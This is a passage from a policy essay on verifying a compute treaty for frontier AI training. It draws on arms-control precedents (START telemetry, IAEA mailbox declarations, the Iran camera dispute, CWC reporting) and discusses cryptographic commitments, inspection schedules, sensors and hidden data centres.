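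In every year from 2012 to 2019, the two sides agreed to share recordings of just one launch each, according to the decisions of their Bilateral Consultative Commission. The commission made its decision about the 2015 launches on 19 April 2016, so the recordings were due by 18 June. A missile launched on 1 January 2015 could have gone unreported for 534 days, and one launched on 31 December for 170.

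START I had been much stricter. Its telemetry protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, gave each side 50 days to deliver the recordings from every flight test and the information needed to interpret them. It also required a precise record of the missile's acceleration. START I limited how much weight missiles could carry, which the other side could estimate from such data. New START limited only the numbers of launchers and warheads, so neither government relied on telemetry to detect violations.

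New START probably protected secrets by limiting what countries had to share, rather than by delaying when they shared it. For any launch that a country might share, it had to announce the radio frequencies in advance and broadcast the measurements without encryption, so the other side could try to record them on the day. But a country could encrypt all other launches, which let it keep its most sensitive tests out of the exchange completely. The treaty also excluded measurements made inside the re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads.

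The parties to a compute treaty could exchange details about a few projects. For example, each could describe one completed training run a year in depth, which could build confidence without exposing its current work. But a state that chose its own examples would not choose a prohibited run. To check compliance, the verification body would have to choose the runs, and some of them would have to be recent.

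### Prompt reports for a few readers

The alternative to a long lag is to deliver the report promptly to a small group and release parts of it more widely later. Under START I, for example, each government received changes to the other's list of weapons within days but could not immediately publish them. The rules are in the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), which sorts the treaty's notices into three groups. The last column of the table suggests what could go in each group under a compute treaty.

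| Rule for publication under START I | What it covered | Possible counterpart for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Three months after the activity ended | Six-monthly inventories, new facilities | National chip totals |
| After three months, unless the country that sent the notice objected | Movements of mobile missile launchers, transfers to other countries | Chip transfers, completed training runs |
| Not for publication | Coordinates of sites, serial numbers of mobile missiles, notices of test flights | Chip serial numbers, locations of small sites |

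The groups match how quickly the facts go out of date fairly closely. News of a launcher's departure is out of date after three months, but the launcher's base will still be in the same place. The right to object covers cases where the standard period is too short. START I let the objecting country keep a notice secret for as long as it liked. For compute, a renewable limit of perhaps a year would be better, since companies might otherwise ask their governments to object to everything.

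New START let each country publish figures about its own weapons whenever it wanted, but required the other's agreement to release data it had received. Neither could publish coordinates, unique identifiers or site diagrams without agreement. A compute treaty should also let states publish their own totals early, because a government with nothing to hide may want to reassure its neighbours.

Sending declarations promptly to only a few readers solves the conflict over the timing of training runs, provided those readers keep the secret. Inspectors could learn of a run while they still had time to stop it, and competitors could learn of it after it had ended.

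The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers and how long they must stay silent. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. With 20 readers, the chance of a leak is about 5% over three months but 87% over ten years. With 200 readers, it is about 39% over three months. Relying on readers to stay silent therefore works much better for facts that are sensitive only briefly than for permanent ones. A small team could probably keep the timing of a training run secret until the model came out, but it would be unwise to expect it to keep a site's location secret for a decade.

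This calculation leaves out hackers, who could steal the whole archive at once. States can reduce the damage by storing less in one place. For example, a company could keep its detailed logs at home and send the verification body only the chip-hours for each model, with inspectors reading the logs on site when they had a question. The secured computers that Baker and colleagues propose would go further by removing most human readers. They could also protect declarations of holdings.

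Restricting who sees the figures also leaves fewer people to spot a violation. A flight commissioned to photograph the Colossus site revealed the extra turbines there, and the company began to remove them after public complaints. A small official team might miss a similar discrepancy, or come under pressure to ignore it. Publishing the figures later would give outsiders a chance to find what the team had missed, though not in time to stop a run.

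The hardest case is a treaty between two rivals with no international body to receive the declarations. Under START I, each government sent its notices directly to the rival it wanted to keep secrets from. Delaying publication kept the notices from third countries and the press, but not from the other side. The same would be true if Chinese companies' workload reports went directly to Washington, or American ones to Beijing. Both governments have domestic companies that would profit from the information, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether officials had passed it on.

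An international staff would reduce this problem, although it would probably include Americans and Chinese who might report to their governments. The staff could send each government only a national total and any discrepancies, and keep the figures for individual companies confidential. States that did not trust this arrangement could start by submitting only a commitment.

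## Committing to a record now and disclosing it later

A commitment fixes a record without revealing it, which splits the reporting lag into two delays. A state might commit to each day's chip use by that evening and disclose the record six months later. The delay before commitment limits how long the state has to falsify the record, and the delay before disclosure sets how long the contents stay secret.

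### Turning a log into a short code

The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. A widely used one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, or 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one digit gives a completely different one. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) sets out two further properties that a treaty would rely on. First, nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text, so the record stays hidden. Second, nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code, so the state can't swap the record later. Finding two texts that share a 256-bit code by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts.

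The record stays hidden only if the text is hard to guess. Suppose a state commits to "Site 3: 12,480 chips". A rival who knows the format and expects fewer than a million chips can hash the text with every count up to 999,999 and look for a match, which would take an ordinary computer about a second. The state can prevent this by adding a long random number, called padding, before it hashes the text. With 256 random bits, the rival would have to try about 10^77 values for each possible chip count. The state keeps the padding secret until it opens the record.

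Short padding gives much less protection. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) gives an example with 300 missile silos and ten-digit padding. If a state published full codes with padding that short, a rival would need at most 3 × 10^12 attempts to decode an entry. A fast graphics card, which can compute about ten billion hashes a second, could make that many attempts in about five minutes. The example also shortens each code to eight characters. A real declaration would need all 64, because a state could find a false entry that matches eight characters after about four billion attempts.

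### Opening one day at one site

Suppose a state has four data centres and commits every evening to that day's use log for each. If it hashed all four logs as a single file, it would have to reveal all of them to prove anything about one. A hash tree avoids this by hashing each log separately and then combining the resulting codes in pairs.

| Code | What the state hashes to get it |
|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3, h4 | Each site's log with its own padding |
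| h12 | h1 and h2 together |
| h34 | h3 and h4 together |
| Top hash | h12 and h34 together |

The state sends only the top hash to the verification body. In September, an inspector asks for the log of site 3 on 14 March. The state supplies that log, its padding, h4 and h12. The inspector hashes the log and padding to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34. If the result matches the top hash received on 14 March, the log is the one the state committed to that evening. The inspector learns nothing about the other three sites.

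The method also works for large numbers of sites. Disclosing one log out of 1,024 requires ten extra hashes, and a year of daily top hashes takes up about 12 kilobytes.

Philippe and colleagues suggest that the state sign each commitment together with a hash of the previous one. The resulting chain commits the state to its whole history, so it cannot later drop the record of an inconvenient day. They also suggest that an outside party supply a random number for the state to include in the record. If inspectors sent a new number each morning and received the top hash each evening, they would know that the state had made the commitment that day.

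The state should commit at the same time every day, even if nothing has happened. If it committed only when a training run began, rivals could tell from the timing alone when it was training. Daily commitments would also make chip counts for surprise reference dates more reliable, because companies could not rewrite their logs after learning the date.

### A complete declaration, opened in stages

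Philippe and colleagues designed their scheme for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete list of sites at the start, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a set of targets if the talks collapsed.

Under the scheme, North Korea would write the complete declaration but hand over only the top hash. As the talks advanced, it would open the entry for one site at a time. The first layer of an entry would give the facility's type, coordinates and status. A second layer, hashed separately, would give the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of nuclear material, and North Korea could open it just before an inspection. Inspectors would then compare the entry with what they found. Each accurate entry would give them more confidence in the entries still closed, especially if they had picked the site at random. North Korea might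 prefer to choose the order and start with sites the United States already knew about.

The obvious way to cheat is to leave a site out of the declaration. To deal with this, Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over North Korea and include an entry in the declaration for every point. Only 100 to 200 of the entries would describe a site, but outsiders could not tell which ones or how many. If the United States suspected there was a site at some location, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether it had declared a site there. If it had, both sides would wait for a planned inspection; otherwise, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection.

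A compute treaty would need a faster version of this rule. A weapons store will probably still be there months later, but a data centre could finish a prohibited training run while both sides waited. So the state should have to open the site's recent use logs as well as prove that it had declared the site.

States can also commit to records before they have agreed on any treaty. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, argue that early records would let a state demonstrate the history of its warheads later. AI companies could likewise start committing to their workload logs now. If a later treaty added up all the stages of a model's training, inspectors could check the stages that took place before the treaty came into force.

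### Proofs about records that stay closed

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system that gives the other side some information immediately. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of entries about its movements, repairs and eventual dismantlement. For every new entry, the owner sends a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden record meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. The proof might show that a journey took no longer than allowed, or that a warhead was at a permitted site.

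At agreed intervals, the other government can choose entries and ask to see particular fields, such as the location. If it also asks for the link to the previous entry, it can start to trace that warhead's history. Without the links, it cannot tell which entries describe the same warhead or how many warheads there are.

Sometimes a state breaks a rule for an innocent reason. In Perry's example, a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours, so the journey takes longer than the treaty allows. Russia cannot produce the usual proof, so it marks the entry as an exception and reveals the reason. The United States can accept the explanation or refer the matter to a joint commission.

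A compute treaty could require companies to prove each day that the total chip-hours logged for each model are still below the limit. A company that exceeded the limit would then have to report it that day or falsify its log, even if nobody was due to open the log for months.

The proofs take a lot of computing. Preparing one took the prototype about 37 minutes on a cloud server, though checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. Some of this computing is needed because the American and Russian governments don't trust each other's hash functions. The system therefore runs one from each country and remains secure if either is sound. The United States and China might want a similar arrangement. Perry estimates that a hash function designed for such proofs would need over a hundred times fewer steps than the American one alone.

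Patton and Podvig's proposal, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, needs no treaty partner. In their example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep at least 200 empty. It publishes the locations of all 300 and a hashed list of the empty ones. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as one run by the Universidad de Chile, selects two entries from the hashed list. The state reveals both entries, partly to guard against listing the same silo twice, and then uncovers one of the two silos for commercial satellites to photograph.

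The draw takes place a day before the demonstration, which Patton and Podvig consider too little time to remove a missile. That seems optimistic, since they estimate only that removing the warheads would take at least several hours, and removing the missile at least several more. Logs of past chip use would not have this problem, because a company that switched off its chips after the draw could not change the record it had already committed to for the previous week.

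Repeated openings gradually reveal the list. Patton and Podvig expect a decade of demonstrations to disclose 20 empty silos, but each draw opens two entries, so the number could reach 40. Planners of a compute treaty should likewise count everything inspectors would see over the years.

### The mailbox at the nuclear plant

Some nuclear plants already use a simpler method to file records that inspectors can check later. The operator of a fuel factory might enter each day's receipts, production and shipments in a secure electronic mailbox. The IAEA uses these mailbox declarations mainly to support random inspections at short notice, and states still send their official reports separately.

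Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, trace the mailbox approach to a 1984 proposal for an American enrichment plant. The operator makes its entries on a tamper-resistant computer, the "mailbox", without knowing when inspectors will come. When inspectors arrive, they open the mailbox and compare the entries with the material on site. The operator cannot correct a false figure after learning that they have arrived.

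The operator must also keep incoming and outgoing containers on site for an agreed time so that inspectors can check them. With fewer inspections, the containers have to stay longer. Boyer and colleagues calculate that containers at an enrichment plant would have to stay for 32 days with six inspections a year, but only 11 days with 18. Either schedule would give about an even chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Boyer and colleagues suggest 10 to 14 inspections a year as a compromise. Under a compute treaty, operators would similarly have to keep the material needed for reruns until inspectors had opened the log.

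Holding declared goods does not help against a violation that leaves nothing behind. In another example, an operator processes undeclared uranium for 19 days and then removes the containers. Inspectors would need 13 random visits a year for an even chance of arriving during those 19 days.

With a mailbox, the operator submits the whole record to a place where inspectors can reach it and the operator can no longer edit it. With a hash, the operator may still have the only copy of the record. If the operator loses or withholds that copy, inspectors have only the hash, and they cannot reconstruct the record from it.

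### The recordings that stayed in Iran

Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows what can happen when a state keeps the data. Under a 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted extra monitoring, including cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then stopped complying in stages. In February 2021 it announced that it would end the extra monitoring on the 23rd.

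Two days before that date, the two sides reached a compromise, which the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes. The IAEA could continue its necessary monitoring for up to three months. Its equipment would keep recording, but inspectors would not see the recordings. Iran had committed to hand them over if the 2015 deal was restored, according to the Arms Control Association.

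When the three months ended in May, hardline members of Iran's parliament demanded that the country's atomic energy organisation delete the footage, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Iran instead agreed to store the data for another month, until 24 June. On 25 June, the IAEA still did not know whether Iran would continue the arrangement.

That June, a drone reportedly damaged a centrifuge parts workshop at Karaj, and the IAEA later found that the storage unit holding a destroyed camera's data was missing, according to USIP's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*. In September, Iran agreed to new memory cards for the cameras but continued to withhold the recordings, according to *Iran to allow new memory cards in UN’s nuclear site cameras* (Karimi and Gambrell, 2021).

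In June 2022, after the IAEA's board censured it, Iran had the monitoring equipment removed, including 27 cameras. Inspectors stored the cameras from three of the sites, with their data, under IAEA seals inside Iran. Seals can reveal tampering, but Iran could still withhold the recordings.

The IAEA (2022) warned that month that it could no longer be fully confident of learning about every centrifuge Iran had made since February 2021, even if Iran returned to the deal. A later report (IAEA, 2022) added that considerable challenges would remain even if Iran supplied all the recordings and they were complete and accurate. There were no new recordings to recover from the period after the cameras came down.

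By September 2025, the IAEA considered part of the loss permanent. According to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency would not be able to restore continuous knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, certain centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The agency had also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, but for a different reason: it withdrew its inspectors after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation.

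### Who should hold the data

Hashes of the recordings would have let the IAEA check them for tampering, but would not have replaced the recordings themselves. To prevent a similar loss, states could send the verification body an encrypted copy of each day's log along with the top hash. The body would then still have a copy if a change of government or a drone strike led to the loss of the state's own copy.

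The decryption key would need equally careful handling. The state could divide it among five holders so that any three could rebuild it. If the holders were the reporting state, its main rival and three neutral governments, the rival would need the help of two neutral governments to read a log early, and the reporting state would need the help of two to block an opening. With a separate key for each site and day, one stolen key would expose only one log.

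A state could still deposit a meaningless file. Inspectors would find out only by decrypting it, so they should open a few randomly chosen logs soon after deposit and compare them with the hashes.

Some states will refuse to send even encrypted logs abroad, because a rival might one day break the encryption. They could deposit only the chip-hours for each model and keep the detailed logs at home under joint seals. But those logs would then have the same weakness as Iran's recordings, because the state holding them could withhold them. A state is most likely to do this when relations have broken down, which is also when others most want to see the records.

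When a record is opened matters as much as where it is stored. Iran's promise to share surveillance camera data with the IAEA depended on the revival of the 2015 deal, and its acting envoy confirmed in Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data* that the agency would get nothing without it. A compute treaty should set an opening date that does not depend on whether other negotiations succeed.

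### False entries and early opening

A commitment doesn't make a record true. A company could log a training run as customer service every evening for 117 days, and every hash would match. Perry acknowledges that the warhead system also depends on accurate data. The United States and Russia have good reason to keep their internal warhead databases accurate, because an error could lead to a lost weapon. AI companies need accurate records of which chips are busy, but mislabeling a job would do little harm to their work.

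A commitment makes lying riskier because the company has to commit to an account the same day, without knowing what evidence inspectors will find later. If electricity records or a former employee contradict the log, the company cannot change it to fit. Companies should still be able to fix honest mistakes by adding a dated correction and leaving the original entry in place.

Inspectors also get no warning from a sealed log. If each log opens after 180 days, a 117-day run will have been over for two months before inspectors can read the log from its first day. Opening a small random sample early would give them some warning. Suppose a company has 20 sites, and each week inspectors open one day's log from each of four randomly chosen sites. Over 12 weeks, they would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one day of a run at any given site, while opening only 3% of the logs. That would leave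 about a month to respond before a 117-day run ended.

A single log may not be enough to reveal a violation, however. Running 10,000 chips on one model for a full day uses 240,000 chip-hours, slightly less than the 281,000 that Scher and colleagues' limit allows on H100s. Inspectors therefore need the right to trace a model back through earlier logs, just as the links in Perry's passports allow them to trace warheads.

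They also need a way to open specific logs when they suspect something. The IAEA can request a special inspection if it considers a state's information inadequate, but it must first consult the state. A compute treaty would need a short deadline for these consultations. Suppose a tip arrives on day 40 of a 117-day run. If the state has seven days to open the logs and governments need another 30 to respond, they can stop the run on day 77. If consultations take 60 days instead of seven, the response comes on day 130, after the model is finished.

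Rivals might misuse this right in order to learn about lawful projects. The treaty could let each party make a few requests a year without giving reasons, and require the verification body's approval for any others. The first opening could cover only the chip-hours for each model at the suspected site over the past month. Inspectors would ask for code or for other sites' logs only if those figures raised further questions.

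### From warheads to chips

Philippe and colleagues, Perry, and Patton and Podvig all designed their commitment schemes to cover nuclear weapons. Philippe and colleagues expect theirs to suit any agreement that requires states to share sensitive information. AI companies could probably adopt such schemes more easily than armed forces, because the companies' workload logs are already digital and software could hash them automatically.

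There would be many more records, but only the proofs would be hard to scale up. Perry's prototype needed 0.16 seconds to commit to a record, so two servers could handle a million jobs a day. A zero-knowledge proof for every job would take about 26,000 servers. A company could instead commit to every job and prove only the daily total for each model. If it were training a few dozen models, it would need a few dozen proofs a day.

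## Inspections and monitoring between reports

An inspector who visits a data centre between reports may find a violation weeks before the next report arrives, or one that the report would have left out. Good inspections can therefore make up for a longer reporting interval. If governments need 30 days to stop a 117-day run on 10,000 chips and have only reports to rely on, the interval and the lag can total at most 87 days. If inspectors would probably find the run by day 87, the state could report every six months.

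Inspectors need a current figure to compare with what they see. The operator therefore has to log its chips and workloads every day, as nuclear plants do with mailbox declarations, even if the state sends its official report only twice a year.

### Known dates and surprise visits

Suppose inspectors hold a lottery each morning to decide whether to visit a site. Visits then arrive at an average rate of r per day, and each finds a violation in progress with probability p. Over a run of D days, the average number of successful visits is rpD. For events that happen at random in this way, the chance of having none is exp(−rpD), so:

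chance of catching the run = 1 − exp(−rpD)

If visits average one every 30 days and p = 0.8, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching the 117-day run. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes 11.7 days, and the chance falls to 27%. The table compares this schedule with others, assuming that a violator who knows the dates starts just after a visit.

| Visits to the site (p = 0.8) | 11.7-day run | 117-day run | 117-day run, caught by day 87 |
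|---|---|---|---|
| Known date every 30 days | 0% | 99% | 96% |
| Random, every 30 days on average | 27% | 96% | 90% |
| Random, every 7 days on average | 74% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Inspections on known dates are slightly better at catching the long training run, because random visits sometimes leave long gaps. If random visits average one every 30 days, there is a 14% chance that no inspector comes in a given 60 days. But inspections on known dates cannot catch the short run, which fits between two visits. A treaty could combine known and random dates, as with the reference dates for chip registers.

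A daily lottery also works better than a promise of exactly one surprise visit a month. With that promise, an operator visited in the first 18 days would know it had time for an 11.7-day run before the month ended without another visit. With the lottery, the chance of a visit tomorrow doesn't depend on whether inspectors came yesterday.

The formula assumes that each visit has an independent chance of detecting a violation. This is probably too optimistic, since a disguise that fools one inspector may well fool the next. Suppose 20% of violators had a disguise that always worked and the rest had none. Random monthly visits would then catch a 117-day run 78% of the time instead of 96%, and extra visits could not raise the figure above 80%.

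The value of p also depends on the violation, since chips are easier to count than workloads are to check. If p were 0.2 for a prohibited run, monthly visits would catch the 117-day run 54% of the time. Until inspectors can check workloads reliably, visits can justify longer intervals between reports on holdings but not between reports on use.

### Inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector chooses when to visit and an operator chooses whether and when to cheat, each anticipating the other. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious studies of these games in the early 1960s.

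Diamond's *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982) gives the best timing for visits that the operator cannot see. Full inspections take place at the start and end of a period of length T, with k shorter visits in between. Each visit is certain to find a violation that has already begun, and the operator wants to stay undetected for as long as possible. With one visit, the inspector should pick a random moment in the first 63% of the period. A visit after that adds little because the operator has no reason to start just before the final inspection. The violation then lasts T/e on average, or 37% of the period, before discovery. For larger numbers of visits, the average is close to T/(2k + 2/3).

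In *Playing for time* (2005), Avenhaus and Canty examined the opposite case, in which the operator sees each visit and can then decide whether to start cheating. If visits never miss a violation or raise a false alarm, the inspector can do no better than to space them evenly, and the average time to discovery is T/(k + 1). In *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), Avenhaus found it very surprising at first sight that the best plan changes from a fixed date to a random one because of what the operator can see.

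The table applies both results, as Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, present them, to a 90-day period.

| Visits in 90 days | Average time to discovery if the operator sees them | If it cannot see them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 days | 33 days |
| 2 | 30 days | 19 days |
| 3 | 22.5 days | 13.5 days |
| 12 | 6.9 days | 3.6 days |

Visits that can miss a violation are less useful. If each visit has an 80% chance of detecting a violation, the averages in the first row rise to 50 and 40 days.

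Inspectors on site are hard to miss, so ordinary visits fit the middle column. Remote checks, such as reading a sensor or ordering a satellite image, can fit the last column. For the same number of checks, keeping them secret can cut the time to discovery almost in half.

Inspectors can get most of this benefit even with a limited choice of dates. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, worked out the results for a single visit under this constraint. In a 13-week quarter with twelve possible dates, one at the end of each week but the last, the average time to discovery is about 36 days, compared with 33 if inspectors can visit at any time.

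In both Diamond's model and Avenhaus and Canty's, every undetected day is equally valuable to the violator. But most of a training run's value comes when the AI model is nearly finished. Evenly spaced visits may minimise the average detection delay and still let every short run finish. An inspection model with a deadline for detection therefore suits a compute treaty better.

### How many visits would deter a violator

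Avenhaus and Krieger describe such a model, which comes from *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001). It divides the year into L periods, each as long as the time within which inspectors must find the violation. If inspectors spread k visits at random over these periods, they catch the violation in time with probability pk/L. Let G be what the operator gains if it succeeds and B what it loses if caught. Ignoring false alarms, cheating doesn't pay if:

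pk/L > G/(G + B)

Avenhaus and Krieger give the example of a night watchman in a museum. A theft takes 15 minutes, the shift lasts 12 hours, and the thief's loss if caught is three times his gain if he succeeds. If the watchman always detects a theft in progress when he makes a round, the threshold for deterrence is twelve rounds a night, or one an hour on average.

For a data centre with 100,000 chips, each period lasts 11.7 days, so there are about 31 in a year. If a visit succeeds with probability p = 0.8, inspectors would need ten visits a year when the penalty is three times the gain, and 20 when the penalty equals the gain. If the gain were more than four times the penalty, even a visit in every period would not deter the operator, because one visit in five would fail.

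That last case may be realistic for AI. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers it possible that a large enough lead in frontier AI would be lasting and decisive. A government that believed this might think the gain far larger than any penalty. Better inspection methods, which raise p, would then matter more than extra visits.

Governments disagreed about the number of visits in early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert and that each reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. Negotiators of a compute treaty would have to make a similar judgement, even if they knew the chance of detection. With random visits to one data centre and p = 0.8, three visits a year would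 have a 54% chance of catching a 117-day run, and seven would have an 83% chance.

Frequent visits would also require many inspectors. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Monthly visits to 500 data centres would mean 6,000 visits a year. To have a 95% chance of catching an 11.7-day run, inspectors would have to visit each site nearly 120 times a year, so at the largest sites it would be simpler to station inspectors permanently.

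### Watching a site continuously

For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. A similar team at a data centre could track chips entering and leaving, but would need sensors to learn what the chips inside were doing. Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow both resident inspectors and sensors.

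The table lists the main kinds of equipment. The problems in the last column come mostly from Baker and colleagues.

| Equipment | What it records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and seals | Movement of chips and access to them | Little, since nuclear inspectors already use them |
| Power sensors | How hard the chips are working | A reliable way to predict how much power a declared workload should use |
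| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Suitable devices, and a method for checking the traffic against the declared workload |
| Security features in chips | Traces of the chip's own activity | Designs that rival states can trust, in chips that companies actually use |

Remote transmission lets inspectors read such equipment without travelling. The IAEA has received data directly from instruments at nuclear sites since 1998, and estimated that this saved it about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They recommend continuous monitoring as the main check on AI, with visits when something looks wrong. The record suggests that an international body could run such a system, but it is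 weaker evidence that the system could identify a prohibited training run, which is much harder than monitoring a sealed store of uranium by camera.

Frequent checks can be useful even if each is unreliable. A sensor with a 10% chance of detecting a violation each day would catch an 11.7-day run 69% of the time, compared with 27% for monthly visits. But this again assumes that each day's chance of detection is independent. A workload whose power use looks innocent on Monday will probably look innocent on Tuesday. Inspectors can address this by using several methods that fail for different reasons. Two independent methods that each catch 80% of violations would together catch 96%.

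Baker and colleagues base their plan on this idea. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: features built into chips, network taps, power and similar sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In July 2025 they judged that, until research made substantial progress, a violator could probably get around the three technical layers. The three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. They designed the system for thousands of chips working for several months, so it might need faster analysis to stop a 12-day run.

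The position in 2026 seems similar. Koopmanschap and Barten say the methods for monitoring known sites have been proposed but not finalised, and David's survey also found that the technical tools were not ready. Inspectors could install cameras, seals and power meters now. These would show whether chips had moved or were running, but often not whether they were training a prohibited model.

Better sensors could also make governments less willing to accept them. Daley warns that improved analysis of monitoring data would help inspectors detect violations but also let them infer more about lawful work. A network tap precise enough to identify a training run might reveal how a company trains its models. The jointly secured computers that Baker and colleagues propose would limit this risk, but nobody had built any when they wrote.

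### Reports at monitored sites

Each sensor shows what happens at only one site, so sensors would miss a prohibited run that a company had split into small stages across several sites. The verification body still needs reports of the total chip-hours used for each model so that it can add up the stages. It also needs reports to match the measurements at each site with approved runs and to learn who owns the chips.

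Sensors would miss some chips. Those in storage or transit draw no power, and clusters too small to justify the equipment would have no sensors. Sensors also break down. During a three-day outage, 100,000 chips could far exceed the draft treaty's limit, and inspectors would have to rely on the operator's log for those days.

If continuous monitoring worked, planners could base the reporting interval at large sites on how long errors in the records could safely build up, which might be several months, rather than on how fast a violator could train a model. Sites without sensors would still need to report often enough for the reports alone to give warning.

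### Sites that no report mentions

No reporting schedule can reveal a hidden site, because a state that leaves a data centre off an annual report can leave it off a daily one too. Routine inspections don't help either, because inspectors don't visit sites they don't know about. Until other states find the building, r is zero and inspectors have no chance of catching a run there, however long it lasts.

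Satellite detection becomes harder as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, which mainly reflects the cooling equipment that larger sites need.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building this small | 28 hours |
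| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 11.7 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 117 days |

The 10-megawatt estimate depends on a single open-source study, which used software to find data centres in satellite images. The software detected every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller sites in the sample. Four sites are too few to establish a precise limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

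The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. An owner might build underground or release the heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They suggest a rough upper bound of a million chips, the number they think researchers would be unable to trace to an owner.

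Electricity records have similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A state could investigate every site above 10 megawatts, but investigating every one above 0.1 megawatts would take far longer. The larger estimate also excludes the millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much power as a 100-chip cluster.

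### Tips and other warnings

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several other sources that need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Customs records might show more chips entering a region than its declared sites could use. Banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Employees, contractors or neighbours might report a site themselves.

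Rewards can encourage such reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In a 2016 case against the bank Merrill Lynch, three people's disclosures led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards. Rewards may work less well when the violator is a government that can watch its staff or stop them from contacting anyone. For this reason, Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person.

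Whistleblowers are more likely to expose long projects than short ones. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden site with 1,000 chips, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The site would need 3.2 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and there is a 96% chance that somebody would report it in that time. The chance drops to 3% for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which would take 11.7 days, although people might also talk while the site is under construction. A government could lower both figures by choosing a small and loyal staff.

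A tip gives useful warning only if inspectors can follow it up. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to request special inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual monitoring data trigger an inspection automatically, so no government has to make the accusation. The trigger would have to be fairly precise. If it wrongly flagged 1% of data centres each year, counting only those above 0.1 megawatts, inspectors would make 100 to 300 unnecessary visits, which they could probably manage. If it also covered millions of ordinary businesses with similar electricity use, the same error rate would lead to tens of thousands of unnecessary visits.

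## Late, missing and suspended reports

A reporting schedule gives timely warning only if states keep to it. Under existing treaties, many states file late, usually for reasons that seem innocent, and sometimes a state stops reporting. Negotiators of a compute treaty would need to decide in advance how to respond in each case.

### How often states miss the deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best public record. Its members had to declare their 2025 activities by 31 March 2026, and 66 states with something to declare met the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Six more reported that they had nothing to declare. It takes about a year to learn how many states were late. For 2024 activities, 69 states filed on time and 21 filed late, so 77% met the deadline.

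Earlier counts leave out the slowest states, so they show a higher on-time share. In June 2025, the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) put the share for the same declarations at 83%, because only 14 of the 21 late states had filed by the end of May. The OPCW also counts a whole declaration as on time if the state files any part of it by the deadline, which raises both figures.

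Some of the 21 were barely late. Belgium filed on 1 April 2025, a day after the deadline, and Ireland on 2 April. Kuwait filed almost a year late, on 30 March 2026.

Punctuality has improved over the long run, though not steadily. The number of states filing late peaked at 48 for the declarations covering 2003, fell to eight for 2018 and jumped to 28 for 2019, for which the deadline came shortly after the pandemic began. In November 2007 the OPCW's Executive Council formally asked members to file on time. The request seems to have achieved little by itself, since between 34 and 47 members were late in each of the next six years.

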